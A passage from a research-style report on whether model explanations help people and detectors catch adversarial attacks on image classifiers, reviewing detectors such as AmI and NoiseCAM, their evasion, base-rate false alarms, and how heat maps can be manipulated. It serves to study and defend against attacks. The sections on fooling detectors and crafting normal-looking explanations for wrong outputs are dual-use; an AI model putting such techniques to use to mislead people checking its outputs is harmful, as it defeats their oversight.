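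David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the problem of time for military systems in an essay for IEEE Spectrum. His main recommendation is to keep people involved wherever possible, because attacks that fool a classifier rarely affect a person, who would not mistake a turtle for a rifle because of a little noise in the picture. But he thinks keeping people involved will often be impossible in intelligence and surveillance, where AI systems sift far more data than people could examine.

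Danks considers whether such systems could provide evidence or explanations detailed enough for a person to recognise an attack, and sees three obstacles. Requiring explainable models may limit performance, though he calls this arguable. People may not have time to look at the evidence. The evidence may also no longer exist, because a sensor that does some of the processing itself might pass on only unusual cases, and the system might not keep the original image.

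An analyst who receives the label "rifle" and a sentence about a barrel and a stock, but no picture, can't tell what the sensor recorded. Danks asks for "evidence or explanations", but only evidence would solve this problem. If the analyst had the picture, she would see a turtle, whatever reasons came with it. More detailed reasons wouldn't help on their own, because she would have nothing to check them against.

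### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong explanations

Atakishiyev and colleagues set out the four possible combinations of action and explanation for a self-driving car. They illustrate these partly with an experiment in which they showed Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, six driving scenes of 4 to 12 seconds each.

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
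| **Correct action** | The car drives properly and the explanation fits the scene | The car turns right; asked why it is turning left, the model answers that it is avoiding oncoming traffic |
| **Incorrect action** | The car runs a red light, and the explanation is that it made a mistake because the light was red | The car runs a red light, and the explanation is that the light turned green |

Video-LLaVA handled straightforward questions about three scenes well. It failed on the other three scenes, two of which came with deliberately misleading questions. In one of those two, it reported a red traffic light when the scene had no traffic light. The example of a wrong action with a correct explanation is a suggestion of how such a system should respond, not a result.

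In this table, an explanation is "correct" if it fits the scene. Video-LLaVA received only a video and a question, with no information about how the car was controlled, so its explanations could faithfully report a driving system's computation only by luck. If a car ran a red light because it misread the light as green, the faithful explanation would be "the light was green", which Atakishiyev and colleagues would count as incorrect. The explanation they count as correct, that the car should have stopped, is a separate model's judgement of the action, based on the video.

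That second opinion could be valuable as a form of verification, although it could also be wrong, and an attack on the sign or the light might fool both models. Its value comes from an independent view of the scene, which a second model could provide by outputting "red light" without any explanation.

The table also includes information that a passenger doesn't have. She sees the car's action and the explanation, but not which of the four cases she is in. If the car drives on and the display shows "the light turned green", everything may be in order or she may be in the worst case, and she has to look at the light to find out.

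### When a bad reason is evidence of an error

Defenders of explanations can accept much of this and reply that they only need bad explanations to cast doubt on outputs, not good ones to prove outputs right. A heat map concentrated on the stickers, for example, might cast such doubt.

Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision and the stronger evidence needed to overturn it. They are writing about people who want to challenge decisions such as a loan refusal, but the distinction helps here too. An absurd reason could easily be enough to trigger a review, but that is useful only if there is time for one, which an analyst may have and a driver usually won't.

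Their examples also show that people can use an explanation to expose an error because they know something relevant that doesn't come from the model. In one, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records contain the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that the bank would have approved her if the ratio had been below a certain level. She can calculate that her ratio is already below that level, so she would discover the mistake. In another, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron, so he has good reason to think the prediction doesn't apply to him.

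Even then, Aisha needs luck to receive the one counterfactual that mentions her ratio. Huang and Grote note that the bank could find the error more reliably by asking her to confirm that its records are correct.

The claim that bad reasons can undermine trust while good reasons can't establish it also needs a small correction. If wrong outputs come with absurd reasons more often than right ones do, then the absence of an absurd reason must be some evidence that an output is right. Suppose that 10 percent of outputs are wrong, that 40 percent of wrong outputs have an absurd reason, and that 5 percent of right outputs do. Then

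$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{absurd reason})=\frac{0.40\times0.10}{0.40\times0.10+0.05\times0.90}\approx 0.47,$$

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{normal reason})=\frac{0.60\times0.10}{0.60\times0.10+0.95\times0.90}\approx 0.07 .$$

An absurd reason raises the chance of an error from 10 to 47 percent, and a normal-looking reason lowers it from 10 to 7 percent. An absurd reason therefore undermines trust much more than a normal-looking one establishes it, though the difference is one of degree.

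These numbers assume that the errors are accidental, but an attacker can look for wrong outputs whose reasons seem normal. If she can reduce the share of absurd reasons among wrong outputs to 5 percent, the same as for right outputs, both probabilities return to 10 percent and the defender learns nothing from the explanation. The 100-feature attack comes close to this, even though it wasn't designed to. So the reply is logically sound, but its value for security depends on how hard it is to fool a real model while keeping its reasons normal.

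The defence also depends on whether people treat a strange reason as a warning. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) accept that an explanation may at best reveal an obvious mismatch between how a model decided and how it should have. But they think that when a reason conflicts with people's intuitions, people will often find it easier to explain the conflict away. A reason that fits their intuitions may just confirm what they already believed.

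### Reasons that make checking cheaper

A rationale can also be useful by showing people where to look. Suppose a model reports a military vehicle somewhere in an aerial photograph of a whole town. An analyst might need an hour to search the photograph, but only a few seconds to check a marked spot. She can judge for herself what is there without trusting the model, so the mark is useful if it is in the right place, even if it doesn't faithfully show how the model reached its answer.

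This benefit is real, and the driver argument doesn't apply to it because the analyst can see the evidence but hasn't yet found it. Its size depends on how long the search would otherwise take. The time saved is close to zero for a road sign directly ahead, but it could be considerable for an intelligence analyst with hundreds of large images, provided that the system has kept them.

A mark helps the analyst reject a vehicle that isn't there, but if the attack has hidden a real vehicle, there will be no mark and no reason to look. An attacker who can influence the mark can also use it to draw the analyst's attention away from signs of tampering.

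People may also assume an answer is right because they have found the evidence cited for it. Fok and Weld discuss models that classify reviews as positive or negative and highlight the words that most influenced the classification. A reader can quickly confirm that the highlighted words are in the review, but the classification may still be wrong, because the words may be sarcastic or a later sentence may reverse their meaning. Fok and Weld report that user studies found such highlights no more helpful than the model's confidence score, and they think the highlights may create a false sense of trust.

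### Explanations that a person can check

Some explanations do give grounds for believing an output, and Fok and Weld think only these reliably help people decide whether to accept advice in individual cases. They argue that an explanation helps with this only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They leave aside other uses, such as debugging or auditing a model.

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI system that has to say whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it just answers "yes", the only way to check is to solve the maze. If it also draws the route, a person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the route to a certificate in computer science, a piece of evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem easy to check. For example, it can take exponentially long to decide whether three colours are enough to colour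 the points of a network so that no two linked points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once.

A valid route proves that the answer is "yes" whether or not it describes how the system solved the maze. The system might have guessed, or copied the answer from somewhere else. This is why Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation helps someone decide. In this report's terms, the route is a justification, and people call it an explanation because it comes with the answer.

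This kind of explanation also resists attack. In the earlier notation, the attacker needs a wrong output whose explanation falls inside $S$, the set that the defender accepts. This may be easy if $S$ contains everything that looks normal, but it is impossible if $S$ contains only valid proofs of the answer, because a wrong answer has no valid proof. This holds whatever the attacker does to the model, as long as the person checking the route can see the real maze.

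Fok and Weld compared this idea with published experiments on people who received advice from an AI system. They were looking for cases in which the person and the system together did better than either did alone. Their table has 29 entries:

- In 21, the explanations didn't allow verification, and the combination didn't do better.
- In three, the explanations didn't allow verification and the combination did do better, but it also did better when people saw only the advice and a confidence score.
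- In five, the explanations did allow verification, and the combination did better. The tasks were mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people worked through in a dialogue with the system.

The pattern fits the theory very well, perhaps partly because of how the table was made. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results of the experiments were public, and there were only five successes. The table also doesn't separate accidental errors from deliberate attacks.

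Verification also often works for only one answer. A valid route proves that a maze has a solution, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none, so an attacker who wanted the system to wrongly answer "no" would not face this check. In question answering, a quoted passage lets a person verify the answer only if the source is trustworthy, so an attacker might alter the source.

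The largest limitation is that most tasks, unlike mazes, don't allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld say this of the usual subjects of explanation research, such as predicting reoffending or supporting medical decisions, and it seems true of reading road signs too. Nothing drawn on a picture can prove that it shows a stop sign the way a line through a maze proves there is a route. A trusted map that records the sign would be good evidence, but that evidence would come from the map, not from an explanation of what the classifier did.

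### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

All of this assumes that whoever supplies the explanation wants it to be accurate. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, summarise one of their papers about situations where that isn't so. They call a situation "adversarial" when the provider of an AI system and the person it affects have conflicting interests. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial situation with the applicant, even though nobody has tampered with any input. A doctor and patient who both want an early diagnosis are in a cooperative one.

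Raidl and colleagues argue that explanation methods can't do what people expect of them when interests conflict. A complex model's decision usually has many plausible explanations, and which one appears depends on the training data, the precise shape of the model's decision boundary and the choice of explanation method. The provider controls all of these, so it can offer an explanation that sounds reasonable and makes the decision hard to contest. Huang and Grote have the same concern about counterfactuals, since a company could choose from many true ones and leave out any that reveal discrimination.

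According to Raidl and colleagues, an outsider can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the prediction, and that test would miss more sophisticated deceptions. The 100-feature classifier would pass it after the attack, because its attributions still add up to its score.

The conflicted provider and the attacker with stickers both benefit from how many explanations can sound right. The provider picks a convenient explanation for a decision it has already made, while the attacker picks an input that will have a convenient explanation. Either way, a person who judges the output by how reasonable the explanation sounds is relying on something the adversary can influence.

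Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which a driverless car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly and there are no witnesses. They suggest that a log of the car's actions and explanations could help investigators find out what happened. If someone had tampered with a sign, a faithful log might record the misreading that led to the accident. But the manufacturer would have designed the explanation system and would have a stake in the findings. Investigators could compare the log with what was on the road if they also had the camera and sensor recordings. With the log alone, they would have nothing to check it against.

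## Whether an attack shows up in the explanation

An attack made the 100-feature classifier in the last section give a wrong answer while barely changing its attributions. That classifier was linear, however, and attacks on deep networks may change the attributions more noticeably. Several teams have built detectors that look for such changes, and most report catching more than 90% of attacks. The results were much worse when other researchers re-examined one of these detectors, and when another team tried the idea on road signs.

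### How an explanation-based detector works

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built a detector whose main steps recur in many of the others. They started with two finished image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then built a detector for each in four steps:

1. They gathered clean images and attacked many of them, using a range of published attacks with varied strengths and randomly chosen target labels. They kept only the attacked images that fooled the classifier. For CIFAR-10, this gave them 19,463 clean images and 10,134 attacked ones for training.
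2. They computed SHAP values for every image. They did not score pixels, but the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, which respond to high-level features. Each neuron received a separate score for its contribution to each possible label. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 of these neurons and ten labels, so every image produced a list of 640 numbers, which they call its signature.
3. They trained a second, smaller network to tell the signatures of clean images from those of attacked ones. For a new signature, this network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means a closer resemblance to the attacked images.
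4. To use the detector, a defender picks a threshold and raises an alarm whenever the output is above it.

If $E(x)$ is the signature of input $x$, $g$ is the second network and $t$ is the threshold, the detector raises an alarm when

$$g(E(x)) > t .$$

Under this rule, the set $S$ of explanations that the defender accepts contains every signature with a score of $t$ or less. Lowering $t$ shrinks $S$, so the detector catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. A signature only has to differ between clean and attacked images, and nobody has to read it or find it plausible.

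Because the results depend on $t$, researchers often report a measure that covers all thresholds, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Fidel and colleagues obtained 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. They then repeated the experiment many times, each time leaving one type of attack out of the training and testing on that type alone. The AUC stayed about the same, at 0.965 and 0.973, which is encouraging because a defender can't know in advance which attack is coming.

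However, none of these attackers knew about the detector. Many of the attacks used full knowledge of the classifier, but they aimed only to change its label. Fidel and colleagues leave attacks on the detector itself to future work, but say these would not be trivial, because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable and so gives the attacker no gradient to follow. That is weak reassurance, given that adaptive attacks got past all seven of the 2018 conference defences that relied on disrupting gradients.

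It is also unclear how much the explanation contributes. In a network whose last layer simply weighs these neurons and adds them up, the SHAP value of neuron $i$ for label $c$ is

$$w_{ci}\,(a_i-\bar a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar a_i$ is its average over a set of reference images and $w_{ci}$ is a fixed weight. A detector trained on the raw activations would therefore have much the same information. The experiment is good evidence that these attacks disturb the inside of the network. It is weaker evidence that a defender needs an explanation method to notice the disturbance.

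### Why attacked images have unusual attributions

Fidel and colleagues explain the difference using a distinction from Ilyas and others between robust and non-robust features, both of which help to predict the label. Robust features, such as a car's wheels and windows, survive small changes to the picture. Non-robust features are faint patterns that people don't notice and that a small change can reverse. An attacker with a tight limit on $d$ can't remove the wheels, so the attack has to work through the faint patterns. The network's answer then depends unusually heavily on non-robust features, and the attributions should reflect that.

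In one example that fits this account, Fidel and colleagues attacked a picture of a car so that the network labelled it a cat. The signatures of ordinary cars have five distinctive rows, and those of ordinary cats have a recognisable cluster of high values. The attacked picture's signature had two of the five car rows and part of the cat cluster. Those two rows may correspond to robust car features that the attack couldn't change, although they call this speculation. They also plotted the signatures of CIFAR-10 images on a two-dimensional map, where the clean images formed ten clusters, one for each label, and the attacked images formed another.

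This account gives a reason to expect unusual attributions when an attacker cares only about the label. Such an attacker stops as soon as the label changes and has no reason to remove the mixture of car and cat. The account doesn't show that an adaptive attacker would have to leave such a mixture.

### Higher scores, and a disagreement about Integrated Gradients

Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, reported even better results, this time with attributions for pixels. They used 10,000 pairs of ImageNet images, each a photograph and an attacked copy. They computed attributions for every image with a method that combines SHAP and Integrated Gradients, then trained two simple off-the-shelf classifiers to tell the clean attributions from the attacked ones. Accuracy on the fifth of the pairs held back for testing ranged from 98.96 to 99.87 percent, and the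 better classifier made about five to eight mistakes in roughly 4,000 images.

In one of their pairs, the network labelled the clean photograph "African elephant" with 99.00 percent confidence and the attacked copy "ping-pong ball" with 99.21 percent. As with the photograph of Healy Hall, the confidence score didn't reveal the attack, but the attributions for the attacked copy were visibly smaller. Saito and Wang found a similar difference in the distribution of attributions across 1,000 test images. They suggest that a network can't supply enough "evidence" for its answer when the image has been attacked.

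All the attacks came from the iterative fast gradient sign family, and the detector was trained on the same family. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, and Saito and Wang leave other kinds of attacker to future work. A score this high may mean that attacks always leave a strong trace, or that this attack, at this strength, leaves one that is easy to learn.

There is some reason to suspect the latter. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods on several security tasks, including detecting attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They measured how widely the attributions were spread within each image. The spread differed between clean and attacked images with gradient saliency, but there was no statistically significant difference with Integrated Gradients. Saito and Wang had obtained near-perfect results with a method closely related to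 Integrated Gradients.

Both findings can be right. Saito and Wang trained a classifier on the whole set of attributions, while Bhusal and colleagues reduced each set to one number, which could easily lose a subtle pattern. The two studies also used different images, networks and attacks. But their disagreement suggests that whether an attack shows up in an explanation depends a lot on how the defender computes and summarises that explanation.

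The choice of that one number also affected how many attacks were caught. Bhusal and colleagues tried two standard measures of spread, and raised an alarm when the value crossed a threshold. On MNIST, the first measure caught 93.6 percent of attacks and the second caught 82.4 percent. On CIFAR-10 the ranking reversed, with the first catching 82.9 percent and the second 93.5 percent. A defender with a new set of images would have to test both measures on attacks that resemble the real ones.

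### Training only on clean explanations

A detector that never trains on attacks avoids part of this problem. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, built one for MNIST using gradient saliency maps. For each digit, they collected the saliency maps of clean training images that the classifier had labelled as that digit. They then trained a small network to compress each map from 784 numbers to 64 and rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild maps like those it trained on and tends to rebuild others badly.

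When a new image arrives and the classifier labels it $c$, the detector computes the saliency map $E(x)$, rebuilds it with the network $r_c$ for that digit, and raises an alarm if the error is above a threshold:

$$L\big(r_c(E(x)),\,E(x)\big) > t_c .$$

An attacked "3" that the classifier labels an "8" would therefore need a saliency map that looks like those of ordinary eights.

Ko and Lim tested three gradient attacks at a strength that is common for MNIST. The average AUC was 0.958 for the fast gradient sign attack and 0.994 for each of the two iterative attacks. The main attraction of the design is that the same detector detected all three without having seen any of them in training. Weaker attacks were harder to detect, but the average AUC stayed above 0.95 even at half the strength.

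The attacker in this study had the classifier's weights and its training and test images, but made no attempt to avoid the detector. The choice of data also limits how useful the results are to a defender. MNIST consists of small, centred digits on a plain background, so the saliency maps for one digit are probably much more alike than those for stop signs in different weather would be. A detector that flags anything unfamiliar will also flag unusual clean images, and a set of varied photographs would contain many more of these.

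### What happened to AmI

AmI, from *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018), is the explanation-based detector that other researchers have examined most closely. It is designed for face recognition and tries to check automatically whether an identification depends on features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In one of the paper's examples, changes too slight to notice made the network VGG-Face identify a picture of the actress Isla Fisher as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth were practically the same as before, so the new answer can't have depended mainly on them.

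It begins by finding neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as the nose. Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed a lot, then pasted the same nose onto other people's faces and noted which hardly changed. They called the neurons that passed both tests witnesses. Each feature had fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer, out of as many as 4,096 neurons.

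AmI then makes a modified copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons. Both networks identify the person in each new picture, and AmI raises an alarm if their answers differ. The modification is meant to preserve identifications based on eyes and noses and disrupt those based on faint patterns.

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 attacked images for each kind and setting. On average, AmI caught 94 percent of the attacked images. It wrongly flagged 9.91 percent of clean images from one collection of faces and 8.97 percent of 1,000 clean images from another. None of the attackers knew about AmI.

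Some of their additional tests raise doubts about whether the witnesses explain AmI's success at detecting attacks. When they removed the witnesses for the nose, AmI caught about as many attacks as before, but false alarms rose from 9.91 to 27.41 percent. When they strengthened the witnesses without weakening the other neurons, AmI caught between 8 and 19 percent of attacks that used a patch or a pair of patterned glasses. When they only weakened the other neurons, it caught between 71 and 99 percent, depending on the attack. This weakening included cropping and stretching the activation patterns of some neurons. Many attacks depend on finely tuned patterns, so they may have failed because the modified network disturbed those patterns, and not because it relied on facial features such as the nose.

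The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in late 2018. A few months later, Carlini (2019) found in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI's detection rate for untargeted attacks fell to zero, below its false-alarm rate, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade the detector.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, came to AmI's partial defence. They objected that Carlini had counted only AmI's misses, and reported that a change to one setting made AmI detect his attacks after all. Two of them later revised the work as Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. The setting is $\beta$, which controls how much AmI strengthens a witness. It multiplies the witness's activation $v$ by

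$$2.15-e^{-(v-m)/(\beta\sigma)},$$

where $m$ is the lowest activation and $\sigma$ measures the spread. A smaller $\beta$ means more strengthening. For a witness three units of $\sigma$ above the minimum, the multiplier is about 1.20 when $\beta$ is 60, and about 1.60 when $\beta$ is 5.

Tao and colleagues give $\beta=60$ as their setting. With that value, Ma and Ye could not reproduce the published detection rates, although they used the same code and data. They could match each rate exactly, but only by choosing a different $\beta$ for almost every attack:

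| Attack | Published rate | Rate with $\beta=60$ | $\beta$ that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one fixed target label | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, target next to the correct label | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, one fixed target label | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, target next to the correct label | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterative gradient | 90% | 61% | 14 |

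Ma and Ye conclude that the published accuracy came from tuning $\beta$. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tune the detector for it. She could use a low $\beta$ for everything, but that might produce more false alarms. Neither version of the replication reports how often the tuned detector flags ordinary photographs.

Their own results suggest that this could be a serious problem. With $\beta=5$, the setting that caught Carlini's attacks, they ran AmI on 6,705 images produced by an attack algorithm. AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the face recogniser, but it also flagged 4,948 (92 percent) of the 5,385 that didn't. An attacker had altered those images too, and a defender might want to know about failed attacks. But a detector that flags nearly every image will miss few successful attacks, so the perfect detection rate is not much of an achievement.

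The 2025 version directly compares the two settings on only three images, all of which had previously got past AmI. Nobody in this exchange tested AmI against an attacker who knew that $\beta$ was now 5. The objection that Carlini counted only misses is fairly weak in a security setting, because an attacker needs only one image that works.

Ma and Ye similarly complain that Tao's evaluation overlooked false alarms. That isn't quite fair, since the original paper reports the 9.91 percent figure. Their more useful finding is that AmI's results on the same pictures changed with the operating system and software library, although they compared only a handful of images. They still think explanations are a promising way to detect attacks, but they consider AmI too dependent on its settings for practical use.

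### NoiseCAM on German traffic signs

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation-based detector on real photographs of road signs. They used a German collection of more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes and trained a small network that labelled 90.3 percent of clean test images correctly. They then attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method at four strengths, from about 2.5 to 25 brightness steps per pixel. At the higher strengths, more than 90 percent of attacks succeeded.

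Their detector was NoiseCAM, which Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) had introduced. NoiseCAM computes two heat maps related to Grad-CAM: a coarse one that weights whole layers of features, and a finer one that weights each location separately. Subtracting the finer weights from the coarse ones should leave activity that the real features of the sign don't explain. There should be almost none of this in a clean image, but a clear pattern of it in an attacked one.

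Pan and colleagues also used a harder test than the other studies. They mixed the clean images with copies containing random noise about as large as the attack, so the detector had to tell an attack from harmless interference. The earlier studies compared attacked images with untouched ones, so their detectors may have partly learned to recognise any disturbance. If so, they might also react to rain on the lens.

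NoiseCAM did barely better than guessing, with an accuracy of 51.8 to 52.9 percent and an AUC of 0.52 to 0.53. It detected 45.2 percent of attacks at the weakest strength but only 32.3 percent at the strongest, so it was least likely to detect the attacks that fooled the classifier most reliably.

Pan and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate directly, but it follows from their other figures. If $R$ is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $P$ is the share of its alarms that are real in a test with equal numbers of attacked and unattacked images, the false-alarm rate is

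$$F = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

At the weakest strength, $P$ was 0.52 and NoiseCAM caught 45 percent of attacks, so $F$, the share of harmless images it flagged, was about 42 percent. At the strongest, $P$ was 0.55 and it caught 32 percent of attacks, so $F$ was about 26 percent. These rates also reproduce the reported accuracies, which suggests that the groups were indeed about equal in size.

An alternative threshold, the median score of the randomly noisy images, performed worse. With it, NoiseCAM caught 38.1 percent of attacks and, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged about 50 percent of harmless images. The AUC in that test was 0.39, and a value below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to look less suspicious than harmless ones.

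The heat maps suggest why. In the examples that Pan and colleagues examined, the map for an attacked sign was slightly fainter and more blurred than before the attack, but it still highlighted the same parts of the sign. The deep network behaved like the 100-feature classifier in this respect. A person looking at the map for a speed limit sign would see the digits highlighted and would have no reason to suspect that the network had misread them.

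Detection also varied widely between signs. Under the strongest attack, the AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76 for a 60 km/h limit, a ban on overtaking and a ban on heavy vehicles. It was near or below 0.35 for a 20 km/h limit, a road works warning and "keep left". Pan and colleagues point out that the warning signs, which often mark dangerous stretches of road, were among the harder to protect.

They partly blame the low resolution of the photographs, which were only 32 pixels square. That can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 images are the same size and Fidel and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.966 on them. A more likely reason is that NoiseCAM reduces each image to a single score, while Fidel's detector is a network trained on 640 numbers and thousands of known attacks. If so, attacks on small images leave a trace that a trained detector can pick up but a heat map doesn't show. That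 would support automatic checking, but not showing heat maps to people.

The study covers only one small network, and the attack named in its method description differs from the one in its results, so some details of the set-up are uncertain. Still, NoiseCAM failed against attackers who knew nothing about it, which is the easiest test for a detector. The classifier's confidence score alone, which needs no explanation method, separated attacks from harmless images better (AUC 0.78 to 0.83), but it also raised very many false alarms at the chosen threshold.

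### How many alarms would be real

As an earlier example showed, false alarms far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, even if a detector wrongly flags only 1 percent of clean inputs. AmI's false-alarm rate was about ten times higher. Suppose again that 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 94 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean inputs. These rates are illustrative. The last two are close to what Tao and colleagues reported for AmI, and the share of attacks is a guess that would differ for every system. Among 10,000 inputs, the detector would on average raise 0.94 real alarms and 999.9 false ones, so the share of real alarms would be

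$$\frac{0.94}{0.94+999.9}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}065}.$$

The false-alarm rate matters most here, because catching every attack instead of 94 percent would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000.

This problem tends not to show up in published experiments because a large share of their test images, often half, are attacks. If half the images were attacks, nine out of ten of the same detector's alarms would be real.

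A quick way to compare detectors is to divide the share of attacks each one catches by its false-alarm rate. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by this ratio. For the illustrative detector the ratio is 9.4, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 1,064. For NoiseCAM on road signs it was between 1.1 and 1.2, so an alarm barely changed the odds. Saito and Wang's best result, 99.87 percent accuracy, would give a ratio of about 770 if the error rate were the same on clean and attacked images. With the same starting odds, only about 1 alarm in 14 would be real.

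For half of the alarms to be real, the illustrative detector would have to flag fewer than 1 clean input in 10,000. None of these experiments was large enough to show a rate that low. Saito and Wang tested about 2,000 clean images, and Fidel and colleagues tested just under 10,000 for each classifier, so a detector with no false alarms in either test might still have too many in daily use.

Attacks may be much more common in some places. If 1 in 100 people at a face-recognition gate were trying to fool it, about 1 in 12 of the same detector's alarms would be real. A guard could respond to each alarm by asking for an identity card, which takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on the classifier. In a car, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would flag one ordinary road sign in ten. The car could take another picture, but any stickers an attacker had put on the sign would appear in that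 picture too.

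## Whether explanations stay reliable under attack

Most attacks used to test explanation-based detectors were designed only to change the label. A more careful attacker can also manipulate the explanation so that it looks normal even when the output is wrong. How much protection an explanation gives then depends on how far an attacker can change it and what the defender can do to keep it stable.

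### Which attacks someone could notice

Vadillo and colleagues sort attacks on explainable models by whether the output is wrong and by which label the explanation fits. The road sign examples here are invented:

| Output | Explanation | Example for a stop sign | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | "Stop, because of the pole" | Someone who knows what a good reason looks like |
| Wrong | Fits the wrong output | "Speed Limit 45, because of the black digits" | Someone who can see the sign |
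| Wrong | Still fits the right output | "Speed Limit 45, because of the eight sides" | Someone who compares the reason with the label |
| Wrong | Fits neither | "Speed Limit 45, because of the triangular shape" | Almost anyone who reads it |

A detector trained on the explanations that usually accompany each label might catch every case except the second, where the explanation is normal for its label. It can also miss the third case if the explanation is ambiguous. Heat maps are often ambiguous because they show which parts of the image influenced the output, but not how the model interpreted those parts. A map that highlights the whole face of the sign fits "Stop" and "Speed Limit 45" equally well.

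The first case doesn't endanger a driver, since the car reads the sign correctly. It matters more to a loan applicant, who might spend months fixing the wrong problem. An attacker could also use it against a detector, by triggering alarms about correct outputs until the defender stops taking them seriously.

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on who reads the explanation as on what the attacker changes. According to Vadillo and colleagues, any of these attacks can work on a user with no expertise, while an expert will recognise a wrong output unless the input or the explanation is ambiguous. When nobody has time to step in, as in a self-driving car, the attacker needs only a wrong output and can ignore the explanation. They also describe an attack that exploits an expert's mistake. If a doctor has misread a scan that the model would have classified correctly, an attacker can change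 the model's output to match the doctor's reading, and the doctor then has little reason to question the explanation.

### Why explanations are unstable

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an explanation can be changed greatly while the model's output stays almost unchanged. In one example, they made the explanation, a heat map, spell out the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs each. Barely visible changes to each photograph made its heat map closely resemble that of an unrelated photograph. Every label stayed the same, and the class scores typically changed by about 0.001.

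Gradient saliency shows the slope of the model's score, and the slope can change a lot while the score barely changes. Someone walking along a winding contour line on a hillside stays at the same height, but the direction of steepest climb turns at every bend. The sharper the bends, the shorter the walk needed to change that direction.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a limit. Let $E(x)$ be the gradient of the score at image $x$, and let $H$ be an upper bound on the model's curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. Then for any altered image $x'$

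$$\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert \le H\,\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

Moving the image by 0.05 can change the gradient by at most 5 if the curvature bound is 100, and by at most 0.1 if the bound is 2. If the gradient starts with length 1, a change of 5 could reverse its direction, while a change of 0.1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

Ordinary networks have sharp bends because of a component called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Softplus is a rounded version,

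$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right),$$

and a smaller $\beta$ makes it rounder. As the input $z$ goes from −0.001 to 0.001, the slope of a ReLU goes from 0 to 1, but the slope of a softplus with $\beta=1$ rises by only 0.0005.

The limit applies to gradient saliency and does not show whether the label is right. The 100-feature classifier had no curvature, so its gradient map did not change and gave no sign of the attack.

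### Smoothing

The remedy that takes the least computation smooths the explanation and leaves the classifier unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) computed heat maps from a copy of the classifier with softplus in place of the ReLUs. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps also did much worse than attacks on ordinary ones. SmoothGrad protected about as well, but its averaging took 10 to 50 times as much computation.

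However, the map now describes the smoothed copy rather than the model that chose the label. The classifier is still as easy to fool as before.

The 2020 paper smooths the model instead. The developer can keep the network's weights small during training (weight decay), replace the ReLUs with softplus, or add a penalty for curvature, and the three methods work best together. Measuring curvature exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimated it from random samples. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) includes the exact penalty as a comparison, but only on three tabular datasets, which have far fewer input features than images.

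Dombrowski and colleagues tested their smoothed networks by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images and comparing the heat maps before and after. Smoothing raised the average correlation between the two maps from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient saliency and from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. Accuracy fell only a little with moderate smoothing but a lot with strong smoothing.

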